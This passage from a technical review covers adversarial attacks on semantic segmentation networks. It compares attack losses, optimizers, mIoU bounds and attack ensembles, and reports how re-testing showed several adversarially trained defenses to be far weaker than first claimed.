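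A high value of a bounded loss of this kind can guarantee that pixels are wrong, which summed cross-entropy can't do. A correctly labeled pixel has $p\ge 1/K$, so its loss is at most $1-1/K$, and no pixel's loss exceeds 1. If the average loss is $A$, at least a fraction $1-K(1-A)$ of the pixels must be wrong. With two classes, an average of 0.9 guarantees that at least 80% are wrong. With 21 classes, the average has to reach 0.99 for a similar guarantee, so the bound is of little use until the attack has nearly finished.

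### The loss and the optimizer

Croce and colleagues reported large gains over SegPGD and CosPGD. On their adversarially trained network for Pascal VOC, with a budget of 12/255, CosPGD left 56.6% of pixels correct, while masked cross-entropy left only 31.5%. But the attacks also differed in how they searched, so the choice of loss may not explain the whole gap.

The SegPGD and CosPGD papers provided no code, so Croce and colleagues reimplemented both attacks and ran them with plain PGD at a fixed step size. They tuned the step size at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 and extrapolated it to the others, including 12/255. They ran their own losses with APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size when progress stalls, and added a technique called radius reduction.

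Radius reduction starts the attack with a larger perturbation budget than the final limit. Of 300 steps, the first 90 use twice the final budget, the next 90 use one and a half times that budget, and the last 120 use the final budget itself. Each stage starts from the previous result, moved back within the smaller budget, so the final image stays within the limit. Croce and colleagues introduced this method because attacks sometimes got stuck regardless of the loss, even though a larger budget eventually brought accuracy to zero, which showed that the gradients were informative. For the same total number of steps, radius reduction beat both a single run at constant budget and three shorter runs from random starts in almost every case, with the largest gain at 12/255.

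Matyasko and colleagues later ran every loss with both APGD and radius reduction. The table shows both sets of results, in percent, for the same network at 12/255. The 2023 columns come from Croce and colleagues' paper.

| Loss | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2026 | mIoU, 2023 | mIoU, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | not tested | 53.1 | not tested | 23.2 |
| CosPGD | 56.6 | 34.6 | 26.4 | 12.6 |
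| SegPGD | 45.3 | 35.9 | 15.8 | 11.6 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 38.6 | 38.4 | 15.1 | 15.2 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 31.5 | 31.5 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| Tsallis, changing $q$ | not tested | 30.7 | not tested | 9.7 |

The two losses that had the better optimizer in both tests gave almost the same results each time, so the network and the test are comparable. CosPGD and SegPGD, which had it only in the second test, became much stronger. Masked cross-entropy's lead over CosPGD fell from 25.1 points of accuracy to 3.1, so about 22 of the 25 points came from the search. Its lead over SegPGD fell from 13.8 points to 4.4, so the search accounted for about two thirds of that lead.

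The Jensen-Shannon loss had beaten CosPGD by 18 points and SegPGD by nearly 7, but when all five remedies used the same optimizer, it was the weakest of them on this network. The ranking of CosPGD and SegPGD also changed. CosPGD reduced accuracy less than SegPGD in all 18 of Croce and colleagues' comparisons, but more in 17 of Matyasko and colleagues' 21.

This comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the loss from that of the optimizer. The two teams may have programmed CosPGD differently, and neither ran masked cross-entropy with a fixed step size, which would show how much that loss depends on the search. The fixed-step runs may have been further handicapped by keeping the iterate with the highest loss for each image. If they used CosPGD's own weighted loss for this, they could have kept a poor iterate, because in the two-class case that loss starts to fall again once $p$ drops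 below about 0.14. Croce and colleagues avoided a similar problem with masked cross-entropy by applying the mask only when computing the gradient.

Results on a second network support the same reading. On a robust model for ADE20K, a more varied set of scenes with 151 classes, CosPGD at 12/255 left 19.5% accuracy in the first test and 3.9% in the second. Masked cross-entropy left 3.7% and 3.4%.

Replacing plain cross-entropy still matters a great deal, even with a good optimizer. With the same optimizer, any of the five remedies lowered the Pascal VOC network's accuracy by 15 to 22 points more than cross-entropy did at 12/255, and the remedies differed from one another by less than 8 points. At 8/255, accuracy was between 72.8% and 74.0% with the five remedies and 77.2% with cross-entropy. A poor optimizer hid most of the benefit of CosPGD's weights, since CosPGD with a fixed step did less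 damage than cross-entropy with APGD.

### Which pixels to push on, and when

Matyasko and colleagues first tried fixed values of $q$. On the Pascal VOC network, accuracy was lowest with $q=0.5$ at a budget of 4/255, $q=0$ at 8/255 and $q=-1$ at 12/255. The same values worked best on the robust ADE20K network they tested. Neglecting pixels that were already wrong became more effective as the budget grew.

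This agrees with a conjecture by Croce and colleagues. With a large budget, fooled pixels end up far from the decision boundary and rarely revert, so the attack can ignore them. With a small budget, many pixels stay close to the boundary on either side, so the attack has to keep fooled pixels fooled while it tries to fool others. On a third network, trained for Cityscapes, the best value for accuracy was $-2$ at the smallest budget and $-1$ at the two larger ones, so it didn't show the same rise and fall.

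The fixed values also help test whether the weights are what distinguishes these losses. The Jensen-Shannon loss pulls hardest at a probability of about 0.32, almost the same as the Tsallis loss with $q=0.5$. Although their formulas look nothing alike, the two attacks left the Pascal VOC network with accuracies and mIoU scores within 0.2 points of each other at all three budgets. Agreement that close is partly luck, since cross-entropy scored 52.4% in one of the paper's experiments and 53.1% in another.

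Because no single value of $q$ was best everywhere, the final attack, TsallisPGD, raises $q$ steadily from $-2$ to 1 during the run. At first, the pixels with the most influence on the attack are those where the correct class has a probability of 0.75. This probability falls towards 0 as $q$ rises, and the last step uses ordinary cross-entropy. Matyasko and colleagues chose this schedule from six candidates on separate validation images and used it for every model. Like SegPGD, TsallisPGD starts by focusing on correctly classified pixels and ends by attacking all of them. However, it gives misclassified pixels as much influence as equally confident correct ones only after two thirds of the run, rather than in the first few steps.

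TsallisPGD had the best average rank in their tests, 1.38 for accuracy compared with 2.43 for masked cross-entropy, but the differences in accuracy were small. Across the 21 combinations of network and budget, TsallisPGD's advantage over masked cross-entropy averaged about 0.3 points, and the two attacks never differed by more than 2 points. Masked cross-entropy did better in three of the six Cityscapes tests. When Croce and colleagues repeated a masked attack on the Pascal VOC network from different random starts, the network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 points, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

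A different way to order the pixels is to begin with the easiest. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, first attack only correct pixels with a confidence below 0.8. They then raise the threshold, expecting errors to spread from weak pixels to their more stable neighbors. At step $t$ the threshold is

$$\tau_t=1-0.2\,e^{-0.8t}.$$

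It rises to 0.91 after one step and 0.996 after five. From then on the attack leaves out only pixels with almost complete confidence, which would have close to zero influence on the attack anyway. The loss is then effectively masked cross-entropy, with a weight of 0.7 on objects and 0.3 on the background.

There is little evidence that this order helps. Song and colleagues used Pascal VOC images to compare attacks on two networks, and their method brought mIoU below 3% within ten steps. They didn't compare it with masked cross-entropy, the Jensen-Shannon loss or any attack using APGD. The extra weight on objects may account for much of the gain, since in their preliminary test, attacking only the objects did more damage than attacking every pixel.

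### Accuracy and mIoU favor different weights

In every attack from SegPGD to TsallisPGD, a pixel's weight depends on the network's scores for it and on its true label. The weights do not depend on how common that label is, although label frequency matters for mIoU.

Matyasko and colleagues' results show a trace of this. On the Cityscapes network, with a budget of 0.25/255, the lowest accuracy came with $q=-2$ and the lowest mIoU with $q=0$:

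| $q$ | Accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 63.2% | 33.8% |
| 0 | 64.8% | 32.5% |

An attacker who picked $q$ by one metric would have given up more than a point on the other. The best $q$ differed between the metrics in four of the nine combinations of network and budget, and it was higher for mIoU in all four. A higher $q$ focuses the attack more on pixels with a low $p$. Pixels of small or rare classes probably have lower confidence on average, which would explain the pattern, but the paper doesn't test this.

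Adjusting $q$ is an indirect way to reach rare classes because it affects uncertain pixels the same way whether they show a pedestrian or road. Croce and colleagues' third loss divides each pixel's weight by the size of its class. On the Pascal VOC network at 12/255, this loss reduced mIoU to 6.7%, compared with 10.3% for the same masked loss without class weights, even though it left more pixels correctly classified.

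## 2022 to 2026: attacks on intersection over union itself

Weights that divide by class size come from a bound on mIoU. Croce and colleagues needed a bound because an attacker can't minimize mIoU, as researchers usually report it, one image at a time.

### One score for the whole test set

That form is class-aggregated mIoU, which pools the counts over all test images. (Some researchers instead compute mIoU for each image and average the results.) For example, a test set might have two images and a single class. The union is the set of pixels that have the class in either the prediction or the ground truth. In the second image, the model gets 90 pixels right in a union of 100. The first image has 10 true pixels of the class, and the attacker can choose between two perturbations, X and Y. X makes the model miss all 10 pixels. Y leaves 5 of them correct but makes the model report the class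 at 190 other pixels, so the union grows to 200.

| Perturbation of the first image | IoU of the first image | Pooled IoU | Average of the two images |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0/10 = 0 | 90/110 = 0.818 | 0.450 |
| Y | 5/200 = 0.025 | 95/300 = 0.317 | 0.463 |

X lowers the first image's IoU more than Y does, but Y lowers the pooled score much further. Under X, the first image contributes only 10 pixels to the pooled union, so it barely affects the pooled score. An attacker who minimized IoU separately on each image would choose X and report a pooled score of 0.818.

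A short calculation gives the general rule. Let $\rho$ be the current pooled IoU, and let $i$ and $u$ be the number of correct pixels and the size of the union in the image under attack. Switching to a perturbation with counts $i'$ and $u'$ lowers the pooled score exactly when

$$i'-\rho u' \;<\; i-\rho u .$$

Missing a pixel lowers $i$ by one, and a false positive raises $u$ by one, so a false positive does $\rho$ times as much damage as a miss. But $\rho$ depends on all the other images and on what the attacker does to them, so the attacker can't know how much damage a false positive in this image does until they have attacked the rest of the test set.

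If the score covers only one image, an attacker can differentiate a smooth version of the overlap directly. *Robustifying deep networks for image segmentation* (2019) did so by replacing cross-entropy in the fast gradient sign method with one minus the Dice coefficient, which is closely related to IoU.

### A bound that splits into pixels

Croce and colleagues removed the link between images by dropping the false positives from the denominator:

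$$\mathrm{IoU}_s=\frac{TP_s}{N_s+FP_s}\;\le\;\frac{TP_s}{N_s}.$$

Here $N_s=TP_s+FN_s$ is the number of pixels in the test set that truly belong to class $s$, which no attack can change. The last fraction is the model's accuracy on that class. Averaging over the $K$ classes, and writing $TP_{s,j}$ for the correct pixels of class $s$ in image $j$, gives

$$\mathrm{mIoU}\;\le\;\frac1K\sum_{s=1}^{K}\frac{TP_s}{N_s}\;=\;\sum_j\sum_{s=1}^{K}\frac{TP_{s,j}}{K N_s}.$$

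The middle expression is class-balanced accuracy. The expression on the right writes it as a sum over images, where each correct pixel of class $s$ adds $1/(KN_s)$ regardless of how other pixels are classified. Attacking each image separately therefore minimizes the whole sum.

The bound is also in the direction an attacker needs, since pushing class-balanced accuracy down to 0.1 means mIoU can't be higher than 0.1. In terms of losses, one minus class-balanced accuracy is a lower bound on one minus mIoU. The structured hinge loss is only an upper bound on its task loss, so an attack can raise it without raising the task loss.

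How much the bound gives away depends on the false positives, since $\mathrm{IoU}_s$ equals the class accuracy divided by $1+FP_s/N_s$. The earlier image of 90 road and 10 pedestrian pixels shows both extremes:

| Attack | Road accuracy | Pedestrian accuracy | Class-balanced accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 road pixels become pedestrian | 0.889 | 1 | 0.944 | 0.694 |
| B: 10 pedestrian pixels become road | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
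| C: 5 pedestrian pixels become road | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.724 |

The bound is close for B and C but loose for A, because the ten false pedestrians halve the pedestrian IoU without changing pedestrian accuracy. An attacker who relied on the bound would correctly choose B, but would prefer C to A even though A does more damage.

The effect of a single pixel shows when this matters. Let $U_s$ be the size of the union for class $s$. Changing one correct pixel of class $s$ to class $t$ lowers mIoU by

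$$\frac1K\left[\frac{1}{U_s}+\frac{\mathrm{IoU}_t}{U_t+1}\right].$$

The bound uses the weight $1/N_s$ for the first term and omits the second. On the first flip of attack A, the terms are 1/90 and 1/11, so the bound misses about eight ninths of the damage. The second term shrinks along with $\mathrm{IoU}_t$, so ignoring false positives causes a large error while the model still works well but a small one once most classes have collapsed.

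### The balanced masked loss

Class-balanced accuracy still depends on the decoder's hard choices, so it is as flat as mIoU. For the gradient, Croce and colleagues therefore went back to masked cross-entropy and divided each pixel's loss by the size of its class:

$$L_{\text{bal}}=\frac{1}{N_y}\,\mathbb{1}[\hat y=y]\,(-\log p_y).$$

In the road image, a pedestrian pixel gets nine times the weight of a road pixel. The class sizes come from the training images, so that the attack uses no statistics from the test set. The bound's guarantee applies to the class-balanced accuracy that the attack reaches, which a tester can measure afterwards, and not to the value of the loss.

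They compared five single attacks on six networks at three budgets each. The balanced loss gave the lowest mIoU in 15 of the 18 settings, including two ties. But in 17 settings it left more pixels correct than the same masked loss without class weights, and in the other setting both attacks reduced accuracy to zero. On the robust Pascal VOC network at a budget of 8/255, adding class weights lowered mIoU from 40.6% to 38.4% but raised accuracy from 74.0% to 77.4%.

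The balanced loss did not come first in three settings, all on Pascal VOC. The clearest case was the robust network at 4/255, where it was the weakest of the five attacks, leaving an mIoU of 67.4% compared with 64.8% for SegPGD. The missing second term would explain this, because at that budget the network still labels most pixels correctly and false positives are valuable to the attacker. It would also explain why the balanced loss won or tied all nine settings on ADE20K, where the networks had an mIoU of only 29% to 36% before any attack. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and it doesn't fit one of the three Pascal VOC settings, where the attack reduced mIoU to 1.0% with class weights and 0.3% without.

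### Class weights against confidence weights

In 2026, Matyasko and colleagues compared TsallisPGD with the unweighted masked loss and the Jensen-Shannon loss, but not with the balanced loss. The two papers have three robust networks in common, so their published figures allow a comparison. UPerNet and Segmenter are the network designs, and all scores are percentages.

| Network | Budget | mIoU, balanced | mIoU, TsallisPGD | Accuracy, balanced | Accuracy, TsallisPGD |
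|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, UPerNet | 4/255 | 67.4 | 64.7 | 90.4 | 88.7 |
| | 8/255 | 38.4 | 39.0 | 77.4 | 72.8 |
| | 12/255 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |
| ADE20K, UPerNet | 4/255 | 17.9 | 18.9 | 58.2 | 55.8 |
| | 8/255 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 31.1 | 27.5 |
| | 12/255 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| ADE20K, Segmenter | 4/255 | 15.6 | 16.5 | 57.6 | 55.4 |
| | 8/255 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 37.8 | 34.0 |
| | 12/255 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 11.7 | 9.1 |

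Which attack is stronger depends on the metric. The older balanced loss gave a lower mIoU than TsallisPGD in seven of nine settings, while TsallisPGD gave a lower accuracy in all nine.

The two sets of figures come from matching tests, since both teams used the same optimizer and number of steps. Both papers give 18 mIoU scores for the masked and Jensen-Shannon losses on the three networks, and 17 of these differ by at most 0.2 points. The scores for the masked loss on the ADE20K UPerNet at 8/255 differ by 0.9 points, which could account for half of the balanced loss's 1.8-point lead in that setting. Most of the other leads are too large to be explained by differences in code.

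Croce and colleagues repeated the balanced-loss attack on Pascal VOC with three random seeds. At 4/255 the average mIoU was 69.0%, even higher than in their main table, so bad luck doesn't explain the loss's poor result there either. At 12/255 the average was 6.6%.

Class weights can also beat a larger search. On the VOC network at 12/255, a single balanced run lowered mIoU further than Matyasko and colleagues' combination of several fixed values of $q$, which left it at 7.3%. An attacker could use both kinds of weight by multiplying a pixel's gradient by both $p^{1-q}$ and $1/N_y$, but neither paper tests this.

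### Choosing an attack for each image

Different images are often vulnerable to different attacks, so a careful tester runs several and keeps the most damaging result for each image. For pixel accuracy, this is the perturbation that leaves the fewest correct pixels. For pooled mIoU, the tester faces the same kind of choice as between X and Y, but for every image. With three attacks and the 1,449 validation images of Pascal VOC, there are about $10^{691}$ possible combinations.

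Croce and colleagues search them greedily in SEA, an ensemble of their balanced, masked and Jensen-Shannon attacks:

1. For every image, start with the attack that gives the lowest mIoU on the test set as a whole.
2. Go through the images in random order. For each one, compute the pooled mIoU with the other attacks substituted, and switch if it falls.
3. Repeat until a full round brings no improvement, which usually takes 5 to 10 rounds.

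The program needs only the stored counts for each image, class and attack, so the search takes almost no time compared with running the attacks. In the two-image example, if the search starts with X, replacing it with Y lowers the score from 0.818 to 0.317, so the program switches to Y.

With a single class, this search can't stop above the lowest score that the available perturbations allow. If no single switch satisfies the inequality given earlier, no combination of switches can lower the score, because the differences add up. With many classes, one switch may lower the IoU of "road" and raise that of "pedestrian", and two switches may lower the score only if made together. The search can then stop before it reaches the lowest possible score.

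Even so, selection turned out to be remarkably effective on the robust Pascal VOC network:

| Attacks to choose from | mIoU at 8/255 | mIoU at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon | 41.3% | 15.1% |
| Masked | 40.6% | 10.3% |
| Balanced masked | 38.4% | 6.7% |
| Masked and Jensen-Shannon | 35.2% | 6.0% |
| All three | 34.6% | 5.5% |

Neither the masked nor the Jensen-Shannon loss has class weights, yet choosing between them by pooled mIoU lowered the score more than the attack designed for mIoU did, though it took two runs instead of one. Adding the balanced attack lowered the score by about another half point. An attacker can therefore use the metric to select between attacks, which doesn't require its gradient, and most of the benefit on this network came from that selection. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) likewise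 concludes that testers need a diverse set of strong attacks, because different models are often vulnerable to different ones.

SEA selects attacked images separately for accuracy and mIoU, so the 28.1% accuracy and 5.5% mIoU reported at 12/255 may come from two different sets of images. The selection also requires the true labels of the entire test set, which are available to an evaluator but not to an attacker who receives images one at a time.

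### Fixing the damage and shrinking the change

All these attacks fix a budget and look for the most damage. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, reversed the problem. Their attack, ALMA prox, looks for the smallest change that fools a set share of the $N$ labeled pixels:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_\infty \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_i(x+\delta)\ne y_i\big]\ge 0.99 .$$

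They rejected mIoU as a measure of success, describing it as "biased towards small regions". Class weights exist to exploit exactly that property.

Counting pixels equally means that any 1% of the image may stay correctly classified. In a Cityscapes image, which has about two million pixels, that is roughly 21,000 pixels, enough for a distant pedestrian. If one of the 19 classes were still segmented perfectly, mIoU would be at least 5.3%. In practice, little stayed correct on one undefended Cityscapes network, where mIoU fell to 2.1%.

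Fooling each pixel is a separate constraint, and a flat one. Rony and colleagues replace it with a margin,

$$d_i=\frac{z_{i,y_i}-\max_{k\ne y_i}z_{i,k}}{z_{i,(1)}-z_{i,(3)}},$$

where $z_{i,(1)}$ and $z_{i,(3)}$ are the pixel's largest and third-largest class scores. The margin is positive while the pixel is correct, and the division keeps it from depending on the overall scale of the scores. Every pixel has its own penalty weight, which the attack adjusts after each step according to whether the pixel still resists. SegPGD and its successors set pixel weights by a formula, but ALMA prox finds them by trial. By the end of the run it also drops the most stubborn 1% of pixels, whose weights would otherwise keep growing and force a larger perturbation.

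The size of the change needs separate treatment, because $\|\delta\|_\infty$ depends only on the pixels that moved the most. After each gradient step on the penalties, the attack solves

$$\min_p\; \tfrac12\|p-\delta\|_2^2+\lambda\|p\|_\infty .$$

The solution clips every change at one common level, chosen so that the total amount clipped off equals $\lambda$. For example, with changes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and $\lambda=0.2$, the level is 0.3. The actual attack must also keep pixels between black and white, and it finds the level by a short numerical search.

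On Cityscapes, changes below 0.55/255 were enough for ALMA prox to make the undefended network DeepLabV3+ misclassify 99% of the pixels in every image. The median change was 0.24/255, compared with about 6/255 for Xie and colleagues' dense adversary generation. Arnab and colleagues had reported mIoU scores of around 50% at 1/255 for Cityscapes models, which suggests that such scores can be far above the worst case.

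In the same benchmark, Rony and colleagues ran PGD with cross-entropy and with a closely related margin loss, using 40 steps at each of 13 trial budgets. PGD failed on most Cityscapes images with cross-entropy, but with the margin loss its median perturbation was 17.75/255.

An ordinary image file stores only whole brightness levels, so a change as small as 0.24 of a level would round back to the original. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that neither their attack nor competing attacks produce valid 8-bit images. The results are therefore better evidence of the network's sensitivity than of a practical threat.

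ALMA prox also did much worse on a robust network. Croce and colleagues measured the share of 160 Pascal VOC images on which an attack failed to get 99% of the pixels misclassified. Their masked loss and ALMA prox did about equally well on an undefended network. On an adversarially trained network at 32/255, ALMA prox with its default settings failed on 77% of the images, while the masked loss with fewer steps failed on none.

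### Attacks that see only the labels

An attacker who sees only predicted labels can't use gradients anyway, so the flatness of mIoU is no longer a reason to avoid it. In *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Chen, Shan and colleagues (2024) guided their search by the mIoU of the attacked image. In a preliminary test, they added random noise step by step, keeping a step only if a chosen score fell. Using mIoU as the score worked better than using pixel accuracy on two networks and two datasets. They attribute the difference to pixel accuracy ignoring classes.

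Their full attack moves every pixel up or down by the whole budget, with the same sign along each row or column. It first tries random patterns of lines. Then it flips the signs of smaller and smaller blocks, keeping a flip when mIoU falls. With 50 queries, it cut the mIoU of PSPNet, a standard segmentation network, on Cityscapes from 77.8% to 2.1%. The attack still uses the score of a single image to guide its search, so it would also choose X in the two-image example.

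*SegPAR* counts changed labels because mIoU isn't smooth. Its attacker may change at most about 5% of the pixels, by any amount, and query the model up to 1,000 times. Given Chen and colleagues' results, non-smoothness alone can't be the obstacle to attacking mIoU directly. The attacker doesn't need the true labels either, because it could compute mIoU against the model's prediction on the clean image, which *SegPAR* already uses to count changed labels.

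A count does have one practical advantage: it is easy to credit to a region. The attack trains a small network, the agent, which works on one predicted class at a time. The agent picks pixels inside that class's region and sets each color channel to its minimum or maximum. Its reward for class $k$ is

$$R_k=\frac{1}{25\,n}\sum_{i\in\text{region }k}\big(\hat d_i-d_i\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels altered, and $d_i$ and $\hat d_i$ are 1 if pixel $i$ differs from its original label before and after the new change. An older reward counted every label that changed from one step to the next. If a change fools 10 new pixels but returns 30 fooled ones to their original label, the older count is +40 and the new one −20.

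This reward may reintroduce class size, making the search depend more on class than its stated objective does. The attack aims to alter 5% of each class's region. If $n$ is proportional to the size of the region, the average reward over classes measures the drop in class-balanced accuracy relative to the first prediction, which is close to the quantity in Croce and colleagues' bound.

On 100 Cityscapes images, the attack lowered PSPNet's mIoU from 79.3% to 5.7% by altering 3.5% of the pixels. An earlier method that searches the whole image at once lowered it to 15.3% by altering 4.6%. When both methods used the older reward, searching by class still degraded most classes faster, and scores for traffic signs, traffic lights and people dropped sharply within about 200 queries.

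Counting wrong pixels more accurately didn't always lower mIoU. When the whole-image method used the new reward, PSPNet's mIoU under attack rose from 15.3% to 17.1%, although the method also altered fewer pixels. *SegPAR* suggests that on large images the new reward is too often zero to guide the search. The paper doesn't compare its reward with mIoU itself, so we don't know how much less damage the attack does because it counts pixels instead.

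## 2022 to 2026: robust segmentation models tested again

In 2020, a segmentation network trained to resist attacks appeared to keep an mIoU of 34% under attack, down from 76% on clean images. By 2024, two teams using better attacks had reduced the mIoU of networks trained by the same method to zero, with perturbations of about the same size.

### Batches that were half clean

Xu, Zhao and Jia introduced the training method in *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2020). They wanted a network that does well on both clean and attacked images, so they filled half of each training batch with clean images and half with attacked ones. The training attack took three steps on cross-entropy. On a scale from 0 to 1, each step was 0.01 and the budget was 0.03, or about 8/255.

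Their full method, DDC-AT, also sorts the clean pixels by whether the attack changes their predicted labels. A pixel whose label changes is probably close to a decision boundary, and the same layers may have difficulty learning both its clean and attacked versions. DDC-AT adds two temporary branches. The main branch learns from all attacked pixels and from the clean pixels whose predicted labels stay the same. An auxiliary branch learns from the other clean pixels, and a mask branch learns to distinguish the two groups. Only the main branch remains after training, so the finished network needs no extra computation to run.

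Xu and colleagues reported that the share of sensitive pixels fell almost to zero during training and took this as evidence that the method worked. It also means the three-step attack had almost stopped changing the network's predictions, so the attacked images were probably no longer a hard test.

The next table follows DDC-AT on Pascal VOC, using the network design PSPNet, through successive tests with a budget of about 8/255.

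| Tested by | Attack | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | none | 76.0% |
| | 2 steps on cross-entropy | 75.6% |
| | 4 steps | 47.9% |
| | 6 steps | 33.8% |
| *SegPGD* | 10 steps on cross-entropy | 28.5% |
| | 20 steps | 19.0% |
| | 40 steps | 14.3% |
| | 100 steps | 10.5% |
| Croce and colleagues | 300 steps of SegPGD | 1.3% |
| | SEA, their ensemble of three attacks | 0.0% |

The two-step result overstates the network's robustness, partly because two steps of 0.01 can't use the whole budget. Xu and colleagues wrote that attacks of 10 or 20 steps changed the average mIoU by no more than 2.5 points compared with six, and concluded that the scores had converged. But when *SegPGD* tested the released network, 20 steps left an mIoU almost 15 points below the original six-step figure. The original figures are averages over repeated training runs, which varied by about 4 points, so differences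 between runs are unlikely to explain the gap.

With enough steps, an attack using cross-entropy alone reduced mIoU from 33.8% to 10.5%, so most of this collapse did not come from changing the attack's loss. Only the last ten points or so involved a different loss, and those tests also used more steps.

### SegPGD-AT and the order of the defenses

*SegPGD* proposed a defense called SegPGD-AT. It keeps the half-clean batches but makes the attacked images with the SegPGD attack, which gives more weight to pixels the network still classifies correctly. The network is still trained with ordinary cross-entropy. The table gives PSPNet's mIoU, in percent, on clean images and after 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy.

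| Training | Pascal VOC, clean | Pascal VOC, attacked | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT, 3 steps | 75.9 | 10.5 | 71.9 | 13.0 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 74.5 | 13.9 | 71.3 | 4.0 |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 75.4 | 14.5 | 71.0 | 13.0 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 75.0 | 17.0 | 69.9 | 22.8 |
| SegPGD, 7 steps | 74.5 | 19.2 | 70.2 | 23.1 |

On Cityscapes, using seven attack steps in training instead of three raised SegPGD-AT's score by 10 points. With seven steps, switching the training attack from PGD to SegPGD added only 0.3 points.

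Testing with short attacks can also rank defenses in the wrong order. On Pascal VOC, DDC-AT beat three-step PGD training by 28.5% to 20.0% after 10 attack steps but was behind after 100. On Cityscapes, it trailed by 24.4% to 28.8% after 10 steps but was well ahead after 100.

Croce and colleagues then attacked DDC-AT with a budget of only 2/255. The network still labeled 7.1% of pixels correctly under CosPGD and 3.9% under SegPGD, but only 0.2% under SEA. They write that SegPGD still indicates robustness at this budget, but the network got 96% of its pixels wrong under that attack. Quadrupling CosPGD's budget to 8/255 lowered accuracy only from 7.1% to 4.5%, so its search for a perturbation must have been limiting the attack.

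### Starting from a robust classifier

Segmentation networks usually start from a classifier trained on ImageNet, a very large set of labeled photographs. The classifier serves as the backbone, the part that extracts features, and it normally has no resistance to attacks. Croce and colleagues replaced it with one that other researchers had adversarially trained, then continued adversarial training on segmentation. They call the method PIR-AT, for "pre-trained ImageNet robust" adversarial training.

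Every training image was attacked using PGD on cross-entropy, with a budget of 4/255 and, in the main version, five steps. Each attack step takes about as long as an ordinary training step, so five-step training takes about six times as long as normal training. A robust starting point saves time by reducing the number of epochs, or passes through the training images.

The table shows what SEA left of one network on Pascal VOC. Each cell gives pixel accuracy and then mIoU, in percent.

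| Backbone at the start | Attack steps | Epochs | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 93.4 / 77.4 | 2.6 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 92.9 / 75.9 | 86.7 / 60.8 | 50.2 / 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 93.1 / 76.3 | 86.5 / 59.6 | 44.1 / 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 91.9 / 73.1 | 86.7 / 59.0 | 65.3 / 28.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
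| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 92.8 / 75.5 | 88.6 / 64.8 | 71.5 / 35.1 |

With two attack steps, training for 50 epochs from an ordinary backbone produced almost no robustness. Starting from the robust classifier or training for 300 epochs fixed this. With five attack steps, 50 epochs from the robust classifier matched 300 from the ordinary backbone. This comparison excludes the time spent training the robust classifier, but several such classifiers are free to download.

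If no robust classifier is available, using a stronger training attack is a better use of time than training for more epochs. Training with five attack steps for 50 epochs took about a third as much computation as training with two steps for 300 epochs. Accuracy was the same at 4/255 and 21 points higher at 8/255.

These networks are newer designs than PSPNet, which accounts for part of their lead over DDC-AT. PIR-AT also worked on PSPNet, with an mIoU of 47.7% at 4/255 and 11.2% at 8/255, compared with zero for DDC-AT. It lowered mIoU on clean images by about 7 points. The published mIoU for seven-step SegPGD-AT at 8/255 is higher, at 17.0%, but it was measured with 100 steps of SegPGD, a much weaker test than SEA, so we can't tell from these two figures which network is more robust.

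### Ten attacks on every image

Halmosi and colleagues suspected that the reported robustness of most segmentation models was due to weak testing. Robust classifiers usually lose accuracy on clean images, yet these segmentation models had lost almost none. The researchers tested 22 defended networks and six ordinary ones with ten attacks each, at a budget of 8/255. They kept the most damaging result for each image and each metric.

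The ten included four attacks from an early version of SEA, ALMA prox, dense adversary generation with two step sizes, and another search for the smallest perturbation. Two more attacks were new and use Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each pixel. One maximizes cross-entropy. The other, PAdam-Cos, treats the network's scores for the whole image as a single vector and increases the angle between it and the vector of correct labels.

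The table gives their pixel accuracies for PSPNet, in percent, on clean images and under the worst of the ten attacks.

| Training | Attacked share of each batch | Pascal VOC | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT | half | 91.4 → 0.0 | 92.8 → 0.0 |
| PGD | half | 91.2 → 0.5 | 92.5 → 0.0 |
| SegPGD | half | 88.2 → 0.2 | 91.8 → 0.0 |
| PGD | all | 79.3 → 39.3 | 83.8 → 51.5 |
| SegPGD | all | 79.1 → 46.2 | 83.3 → 69.8 |

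None of the twelve networks trained on batches in which half the images were clean kept more than 0.51% of its pixels correct. These networks were only slightly harder to fool than ordinary ones. Halmosi and colleagues report that ordinary networks withstand changes below about 0.25/255, while the defended networks withstand changes below about 0.5/255. Both limits are smaller than one brightness level in an image file.

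Filling the whole batch with attacked images gave real resistance, but the clean mIoU of PGD training on Pascal VOC fell from 66.7% to 24.3%. The accuracy of 79% also overstates performance, because 74% of the pixels in the validation images are background. Labeling every pixel "background" would score 74% with or without an attack, which is higher than the accuracy of any network in the table under attack on Pascal VOC.

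Halmosi and colleagues conclude from these results that the share of attacked images is the most decisive factor in training. That holds for the recipes they compared, but attacking every training image doesn't guarantee robustness. The network that Croce and colleagues trained from an ordinary backbone with two attack steps still failed completely, even though all its training images were attacked.

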